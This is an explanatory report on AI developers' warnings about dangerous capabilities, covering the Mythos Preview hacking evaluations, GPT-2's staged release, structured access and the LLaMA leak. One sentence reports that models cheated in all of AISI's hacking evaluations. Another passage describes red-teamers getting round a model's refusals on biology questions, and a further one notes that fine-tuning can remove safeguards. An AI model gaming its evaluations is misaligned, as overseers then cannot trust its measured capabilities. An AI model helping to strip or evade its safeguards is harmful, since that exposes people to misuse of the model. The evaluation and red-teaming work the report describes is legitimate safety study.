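# Public warnings by AI labs about dangerous capabilities and how fast those capabilities spread

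## What a warning about a dangerous capability claims

Since 2019, AI developers have occasionally announced that a new model can do something dangerous, limited who may use it, and predicted how soon others would have the same ability. On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write the code to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to a few dozen organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for such abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

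### Four claims

A developer that issues such a warning usually makes four claims: its model has a certain capability, that capability would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, others will have it by a certain time, and someone should therefore limit the model's release or strengthen defences. All four appear in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme that gave outside organisations access to Mythos Preview. The company wrote that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It added that the fallout could be severe, that the ability would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety, and that defenders had to act at once.

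Each claim needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next is false. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it did not know what people might do with cheap machine-written text. GPT-2 could write such text, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, judges in hindsight that the model was harmless, though he says the worry was reasonable at the time.

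The claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous was easier to defend than the forecast of how soon its capabilities would spread. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. That result came out less than a month after Graham's forecast, which gave six months as the earliest date.

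A correct forecast also doesn't settle what anyone should do. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out in May that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. If attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, withholding one model does little to protect anyone, and there is more reason to repair software quickly. But access to GPT-5.5 did not automatically include its full hacking ability. Axios noted that OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public version and gave a less restricted one only to vetted defenders.

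### How a capability test runs

The evidence that a model can do X comes mostly from tests, and a test has five parts: a task, tools, a number of attempts, a scoring rule, and a measure of how well people do the same task. One example is The Last Ones, the simulated attack in the comparison with GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built it.

The test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish and steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the route has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. The model has to map the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out how unfamiliar programs function. It does this through an agent, a program that lets a language model issue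 commands, read the results and choose the next command. The agent has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking software. Each attempt starts afresh and can use up to 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than a word). The score measures how far along the route the model got.

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole 32-step attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

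Ten attempts are too few to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 is the better attacker. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten, and from about 3 to 56 per cent for two in ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 97 per cent when *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10.

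The scoring rule can change a result just as much. ExploitGym, a test by university researchers, gives the model one of 898 known and since repaired flaws and asks for an exploit, meaning working code that uses the flaw to take control of a system. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks within the two-hour limit, or 226 when attacks through a flaw other than the intended one are also counted.

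Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the report on test results and safety published with the model, describes a test in which the model tried to exploit crashes of the Firefox browser. The crashes fell into 50 categories, and the model had five tries at each, 250 in all. A try scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for running any code the attacker likes. Almost every successful try used the same two flaws, whichever category the model had started from, so the 250 tries covered much less ground than 250 separate problems would have. Anthropic ran the test again with those two flaws removed.

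Another weakness of tests on known flaws is that the model may have seen the answers in training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. A model can't remember a flaw that nobody has reported. But nobody knows how many such flaws there were to find, so the results give the number the model found but not the share.

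Testers cannot safely run the whole task for biological weapons, so they ask the model questions about dangerous knowledge, measure how often it refuses, or run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, explains why none of these numbers is enough to measure risk on its own. A model may contain hazardous information but refuse to share it, while another may refuse nearly every question but give usable instructions on the few it answers.

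### Elicitation and lower bounds

A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so under the conditions of the test. Those conditions depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, extra attempts or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, calls a capability claim stated without its elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version did.

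The token budget is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. More tokens cannot undo a task already solved, so the score at the budget where testers stop is a lower bound on the score at any larger budget. How far it lies below the model's ceiling depends on whether the score is still rising at that point. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this effect on hacking tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they do as well on tasks that take 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. Long tasks use the most tokens, so a tight budget cuts off long attacks first, and warnings are usually about those. On a healthcare benchmark, by contrast, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so a low score there is stronger evidence of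 a real limit.

A score can also understate a model's ability when the test isn't hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, on every attempt, so the result doesn't show how much harder a puzzle it could solve. A model may also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. Mythos Preview failed a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the control systems of an industrial plant. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching them.

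Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment with nominees from over 30 countries, notes that models can use shortcuts to reach right answers on multiple-choice tests, which inflates their scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A model's successes on a test therefore set a lower bound on its capability only if testers have checked them.

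### From a test to harm in the world

Even a verified success takes place in an environment the testers built. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and it doesn't penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The 97 per cent calculated above would also be lower if a failed first attempt alerted the victim.

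Software flaws also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. The usual evidence for a flaw is a proof of concept, which shows that someone can trigger the flaw but, as Cheng and colleagues stress, does not show that an attacker could do damage with it. Anthropic publicised, among other finds, a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Automated tools and human reviewers had missed the flaw for years, so finding it is good evidence of ability. But Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

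A dangerous capability leads to harm only if someone wants to cause harm, gets access to the model, gets past its safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop or detect misuse) and finds a target that has not yet fixed the flaw. Capability tests usually cover none of these conditions. But attackers choose their targets, so a tool that works only on badly defended networks is dangerous in proportion to the number of such networks.

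### Open-weight models, closed models and what lies between

Access to a model depends first on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an answer. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, and people use it through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them privately and change them. This lets researchers examine the model, lets small organisations adapt it to their own language or trade, and keeps sensitive data on the user's own computer. It also lets a user remove the safeguards with some further training, out of the developer's sight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) stresses that such a release is irreversible, because deleting the weights from a website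 doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

Between a model that never leaves the company and one that anyone can download, developers have several options.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | Everything | Early version of Mythos Preview, from 24 February 2026 |
| Restricted access | Vetted organisations or people, on agreed terms | Choose users, monitor, withdraw | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
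| Hosted application | The public, through one app or website | Filter, monitor, ban, withdraw | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Customers, whose own software sends requests | Filter, monitor, ban, withdraw | Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Customers, who can also train the model further for their needs | Filter, monitor, ban, withdraw | GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Publish a newer version, which users may ignore | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
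| Weights, training data and code | Anyone, sometimes under a licence that limits use | Publish a newer version, which users may ignore | BLOOM |

A developer can use several of these at once, as OpenAI did with its guarded and less guarded versions of GPT-5.5. It can also move down the list over time, as in a staged release, where it starts with weaker versions or fewer users and watches what happens before going further. It can move back up the list only until the weights are public.

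Diffusion is the spread of a capability. A forecast that "others will have X" may mean that one competitor will have the capability behind filters, or that anyone will be able to run a model that has it, without filters. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

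The lag matters to release decisions because it affects what policy researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Once a comparable open-weight model is out, the marginal risk of the next one looks small. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in risk.

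### What outsiders can check, and when

When a developer issues a warning, it holds nearly all the evidence. Outsiders do not have the model and cannot build their own to compare, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the warning is about hacking, publishing the proof would also help attackers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had not yet fixed over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify". A few bodies such as AISI do get access and publish their findings, but they test only what they have the time and tools for, and nobody else can repeat their work until the model is released.

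A public release does not fully solve this either. In June 2026 several independent organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5, the public version of a later Mythos model with safeguards added. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, so they could not fully evaluate it. When outsiders test a safeguarded model, a low score may reflect the safeguards more than the model's ability.

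Some of the evidence becomes public later. Carlini and colleagues published a hash for many of the flaws and exploits they could not yet describe. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a document. Anyone with the document can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the document from the hash or, in practice, produce a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document once the repair process was over, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw. A match proves that the company had the document in April, but not that the model did the work unaided, and experts still have to judge how serious the flaw is.

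Forecasts can also be checked if they name the event. In April, Graham spoke of other companies releasing similar models within six to eighteen months. In May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that models at the level of Mythos would become "widely available" in six to twelve months. GPT-5.5 counts against Graham's range, but it counts against Cheng's forecast only if a model behind guardrails is widely available.

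The claims about harm and about what to do are the hardest to settle afterwards, because the warning changes what happens. If no wave of attacks follows, the danger may have been small, or defenders may have fixed the flaws in time. A critic can still argue that any attacks that do follow would have happened anyway, with some other model.

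## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab, announced GPT-2, a language model that can continue any passage a user gives it by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as the lab's previous model. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included passages written by the model that stayed coherent for a page or more, along with failures such as fires burning under water. About half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.

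OpenAI feared that people would use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It had already trained one copy further on Amazon reviews, and that copy could write reviews for a given star rating and type of product. So OpenAI released only a much smaller model, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

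### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-2 that it was withholding the model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Many people remember OpenAI calling the model "too dangerous to release", but that phrase is not in the announcement. By November, The Verge was presenting the decision as a firm verdict, with the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). This retelling gets the motive, fear of misuse, roughly right but leaves out OpenAI's doubt.

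It also leaves out the second motive. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reports that staff who tried the model in late 2018 wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text", and that some people urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections. But a senior member of OpenAI also told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly symbolic. The lab wanted researchers to start changing their publication habits while the idea still seemed "like a big joke", so that they would be ready when a model really called for caution. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related design. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the normal way and wanted to draw attention to the risks first.

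### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" came in May, in what MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the lab's stance. At that time it meant publishing the weights of successively larger versions. (The term later became vaguer, as *Staged release* points out, and came to include limited access to a model whose weights stay private.)

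OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter model in February, the 355-million one in May, the 774-million one on 20 August and the full 1.5-billion one on 5 November. It originally reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. OpenAI argued from marginal risk when it released the 355-million model, acknowledging that the risk of misuse was higher than with the smallest model but noting that many others could already train something similar.

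From May, OpenAI also shared the larger models with selected outside researchers under a legal agreement. By August it had four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

### What the studies between stages found

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, collected the results, including those from the partners.

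Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early experiment, a person selected the better stories, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found the selected stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. It said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774-million-parameter model the same day.

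Kreps and McCain then repeated the work without human selection. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of the same New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the sum from 1 to 10.

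| Model | Mean credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

A score of 6.91 equals about 3 out of 4 on each question. Readers often excused errors if the story sounded plausible. One reader objected that a story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the stories.

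The difference in credibility between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The argument works only because the 774-million-parameter model was already public. A small gap means that the larger model adds little risk, though both could still be harmful. The evidence about the gap is also fairly thin, because the researchers used only one news topic and surveyed groups of readers about one model at a time.

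**Extremist propaganda.** The Middlebury team collected four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist texts, and Marxist-Leninist works. They trained a copy of GPT-2 further on each set, then generated about 50 texts from each copy, all beginning with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". To check whether the texts matched the ideology, they compared the most distinctive words and used an algorithm to sort the texts by topic. Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and the topics separated fairly cleanly. The copies made some mistakes, such as a white supremacist text that called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one manifesto had described that view in order to rebut it.

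The experiment showed that someone with a small collection of texts could produce propaganda in the right style. It did not test whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, or how much work it would save a group that already had writers.

OpenAI first tried to detect GPT-2's output with a simple detector based on which words and word pairs appear in a text. On a test where guessing would score 50 per cent, it was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest. A stronger detector, a language model trained for the job, reached about 95 per cent on the largest model's output. But accuracy depended heavily on the settings GPT-2 used to choose its words, and some detectors fell to nearly 50 per cent when those settings differed from the ones they had been trained on.

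Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for a website that has to check everything its users post. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 posts by people, so five out of six flagged posts are genuine. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The Middlebury team thought it more promising to judge whole accounts, since the detector they tried rarely mistook human writing for a machine's. They argued that there was reason to suspect an account if the detector flagged even one or two per cent of its posts. That holds only if the detector wrongly flags a much smaller share of human posts.

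OpenAI monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, a few of them with explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, which suggests that the warning had drawn some of the interest.

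OpenAI admitted that this kind of monitoring would probably miss governments and skilled criminal groups. The monitoring also could not show what people would do with the full model, because for most of the period the public had only the smaller versions.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model. Solaiman and colleagues judged that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They also wrote that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, since motivated people could replicate the results. Although larger language models had come out since August, OpenAI said it was finishing the planned stages partly to give other developers a complete test case of a staged release. The senior staff member Shevlane interviewed acknowledged that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

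### Who copied GPT-2, and who held back

In August OpenAI said it had spoken with "more than five groups" that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them. Some news reports gave the number as exactly five. Others trained similar models and chose not to publish the largest ones. The software company Hugging Face said it did this to match OpenAI's schedule. The Israeli company AI21 thought the fear of fake news was overdone, but followed the schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought about the issue. The chipmaker Nvidia built a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights.

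Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took about two months to build Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. In May they published the training code and the smaller versions, and offered the largest to researchers who emailed them. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

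Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came closest to breaking the schedule early. In June he announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, plus free computing from a Google research programme. OpenAI staff talked to him for an hour about possible misuse but did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the safety of very advanced AI, persuaded him not to publish. Shlegeris argued that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that it was more important that researchers be able to delay a release without ridicule, because a later model might be truly dangerous.

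Leahy's copy was much worse than the original. The usual measure, perplexity, expresses how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On one standard test GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's copy scored 109.47. In an *Addendum*, he doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest model OpenAI had released, though he thought its faults were easy to fix. Some commenters on *The hacker learns to trust*, a forum post about the episode, therefore called his decision purely symbolic. But Leahy had announced his plan before he knew how weak the copy was, and Shlegeris's argument did not depend on the copy's strength.

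Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 22 August. They adapted the code that the Grover team had released. Their copy generally scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than its second largest. *OpenGPT-2* stressed that neither student had worked on language models before, and argued that very many others could therefore do the same. It also said that publishing the model would help people detect machine-written text.

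They put the cost of training at about $50,000. Shevlane reports that the whole project used $500,000 of free computing from Google, because the students trained ten models, though the first turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000. By May 2024, training the smallest GPT-2 cost $20, according to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

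The students made their copy partly because OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-2 itself, which they had first wanted to study. The copy then undermined OpenAI's restriction. They also published their own version of the training data that OpenAI had withheld. Four years later, people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

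### The forecast and the outcome

OpenAI never said how long its lead would last. In February it wrote that some researchers could already reproduce and publish its results. It said withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give people more time to discuss the implications. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that the lab had been unsure whether, and how quickly, others would publish similar systems. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the work in a month or two.

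| 2019 | OpenAI published | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Grover: training code and smaller models |
| June | | Leahy announces a copy, then withholds it |
| August | 774 million | Gokaslan and Cohen publish a 1.5-billion copy; Nvidia publishes code only |
| September | | Largest Grover model; CTRL, a 1.6-billion model from the company Salesforce |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

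The professor was about right on the difficulty. The Grover team needed two months, and Leahy needed about as long for his flawed copy. But the public could not download a close match to the full GPT-2 until just over six months after the announcement. Much of the extra delay came from people who could have published sooner but chose not to. OpenAI's vaguer forecast, that few groups would publish at first, was right until August. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept such a model from malicious users for four to seven months, and calls the policy a partial success. In the last 75 days before OpenAI released the full model, withholding it protected very little, because anyone could download the Brown copy.

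### The argument over the decision

Many academics thought OpenAI was after publicity. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published a day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summed up their complaint that the work was nothing special and that the lab had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. One researcher joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous now that its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record. Journalists had also been able to try the model before other scientists, which added to the suspicion. Shevlane points out that a lab that calls its model a new risk almost inevitably claims a new achievement too, so colleagues tend to hear a boast. His interviews show that OpenAI's staff were also worried in private, which counts against the idea that they invented the danger for the press. But they did want attention, because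 they were partly trying to change how the whole field published.

The complaint about reproducibility was more practical, since other scientists could not check OpenAI's results or build on them without the weights, data and training code. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing the model, because researchers would then have no defence ready when someone malicious built a better one. His team had found that Grover could recognise its own output and that of related models 92 per cent of the time. Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a model also enables misuse, and that such defences can fail. OpenAI could still have met much of this objection by giving more researchers access. When Zellers asked for access, OpenAI offered him only a limited demonstration of a smaller model.

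The EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but did not take a side on whether it should have withheld the model. The criticism was fair in February, when OpenAI had sample texts and a review generator to show but no study of readers, propaganda or detection. One difficulty with waiting for such evidence is that outsiders learn what a model can do mostly by using it after the weights are released, when nobody can take them back.

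OpenAI's defenders could support the staged release even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, wrote in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that researchers would sooner or later build something people could seriously misuse, and asked whether they should wait until then to decide how to handle it. Practicing on a weak model had small drawbacks by comparison. The delay lasted nine months and mostly affected researchers who wanted to study the largest model. Developers were meanwhile using the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar.

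In 2024, Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, compared the decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

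The exaggerated version of the story still circulates. Within about a day of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a user of the forum Hacker News reposted a 2019 Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (surprisetalk, 2026). One reader replied that someone should list all of OpenAI's exaggerated claims, starting with GPT-2.

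## 2020 to 2024: access through an interface, leaked weights and first warnings about biology

In June 2020 OpenAI chose to sell access to GPT-3, which was far more capable than GPT-2, and this time kept the weights private. Customers' software sent text to the model through an API and received a continuation. OpenAI began with a free, private two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

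OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research. The models were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could have run them. Keeping the models on its own servers also let OpenAI respond to misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that the company promised to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). OpenAI found the uses of its models hard to predict, so it planned to start with few users and admit more over time.

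OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time of GPT-2. With GPT-3, it had both business and safety reasons to keep the weights private, so that decision doesn't reveal how dangerous it thought the model was.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name. Under structured access, people can use a model only in ways the developer controls. This requires two sets of controls: use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own copy.

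Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer who publishes only some of the information cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because users either have too little to run the model or enough to do anything they like with it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone determined enough could find a substitute online. Shevlane puts GPT-2 in the same category, which he calls "selective disclosure". OpenAI's smaller versions were worse at everything, including writing fake news.

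With GPT-3, OpenAI could set different rules for different uses. It generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords from a document, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as writing social media posts case by case. Outside developers needed approval for the applications they built. OpenAI could monitor what they sent to the model, limit the number of requests, block an account, and change the rules when it learned something new.

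The developer could also add features gradually. When Shevlane was writing, OpenAI planned to let customers fine-tune GPT-3, meaning train it further on their own data. By January 2024 customers could do this with a successor, GPT-3.5. But each new feature can weaken the developer's control. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users who can fine-tune a closed model may be able to train away its safeguards, much as they can with an open-weight one.

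Monitoring works only if the developer can recognise misuse, but a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. After two years of running the API, OpenAI wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. A developer that has kept the weights private can adjust when this happens. The finding also gives some reason to doubt lists of harms that developers make in advance, including the one OpenAI gave for GPT-2.

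One objection to structured access is that it lets a company, often one with a commercial interest, decide who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights gives each person freedom to use the model but no say over how anyone else uses it. He argues that governments or independent bodies should set the rules for access, so that power over the technology is shared. This answers the objection only where such rules exist, and Shevlane acknowledges that without them the developer keeps the power.

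### How staged release changed its meaning

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, with staged release second. Solaiman found that after GPT-2, developers increasingly kept large language models closed, while models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open. Caution may explain part of this, but large companies also built most of the large models and had commercial reasons to keep them closed.

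Staged release is hard to place on the scale because it describes a change over time. GPT-2 started as a staged release and ended up downloadable. The forum post *Staged release* explains that once developers stopped publishing weights, the term also came to cover admitting only a few users at first or starting without features such as fine-tuning.

Staged releases through an API are much easier to undo than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Each time OpenAI published a larger version of GPT-2, it permanently gave up control of that version, so it had to learn what it could before publishing the next. A company that gives 1,000 more customers access to an API can remove that access the next day. The post's author doubts that staging adds much when a new model is only slightly better than the last and the lab has tested it well, but thinks it matters more if the testing is poor.

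### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a compromise in February 2023 by letting approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, under a non-commercial licence. Researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply, and Meta said it would decide case by case.

A week after Meta began taking requests, a link to the weights appeared on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The link was a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central copy to delete. Meta asked the software site GitHub to take down a copy on copyright grounds. It did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and defended its approach as a balance between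 responsibility and openness.

In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman called restrictions on downloadable models unreliable because a developer cannot tell whether an approved user has passed on the files.

Vetting is unlikely to prevent a leak when many people receive the weights. If a developer sends them to 500 people and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. OpenAI had shared the larger GPT-2 models with only a handful of partners, under a legal agreement. A developer that wants hundreds of outsiders to study a model can expect to keep control of the weights only if they stay on its own servers.

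In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticising the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release and arguing that Meta should have known the model would spread (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They also complained that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking a parent for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But they accepted that open models both help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. Supporters of open-source AI still saw the letter as a threat, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

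The leak proved that limited distribution can fail within days, but not that LLaMA was dangerous. Three months later, the senators' examples of its use were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew after it gave false and troubling answers. Their examples of malware, phishing and fraud involved ChatGPT, a closed model.

### Anthropic's warning about biology

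On 26 July 2023 Anthropic published a warning about a more serious kind of misuse. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months red teaming one of Anthropic's models (deliberately trying to get harmful output from it). They first defined which information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. A weapon depends on many correct pieces of information, so a single alarming answer was not enough. The experts then learned how to question the model and get around its refusals, using a secure connection without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to the public. Anthropic also built quantitative tests of the model's abilities.

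Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported that leading models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas the experts studied, but not all, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person in ways the internet alone would not. It thought the effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It also reported some success in reducing harmful answers by changing how it trained the model and adding filters, and said its public model already had both.

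Anthropic published its general method and conclusions. It withheld the questions, the scores and the areas where the model did best, calling the details highly sensitive, and briefed government officials and other labs privately. Outsiders could not check how often the model had given dangerous answers. Anthropic also did not describe a comparison group working without the model, and it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Its claim that the model offered something beyond what was available on the internet therefore seems to have rested on the experts' judgement.

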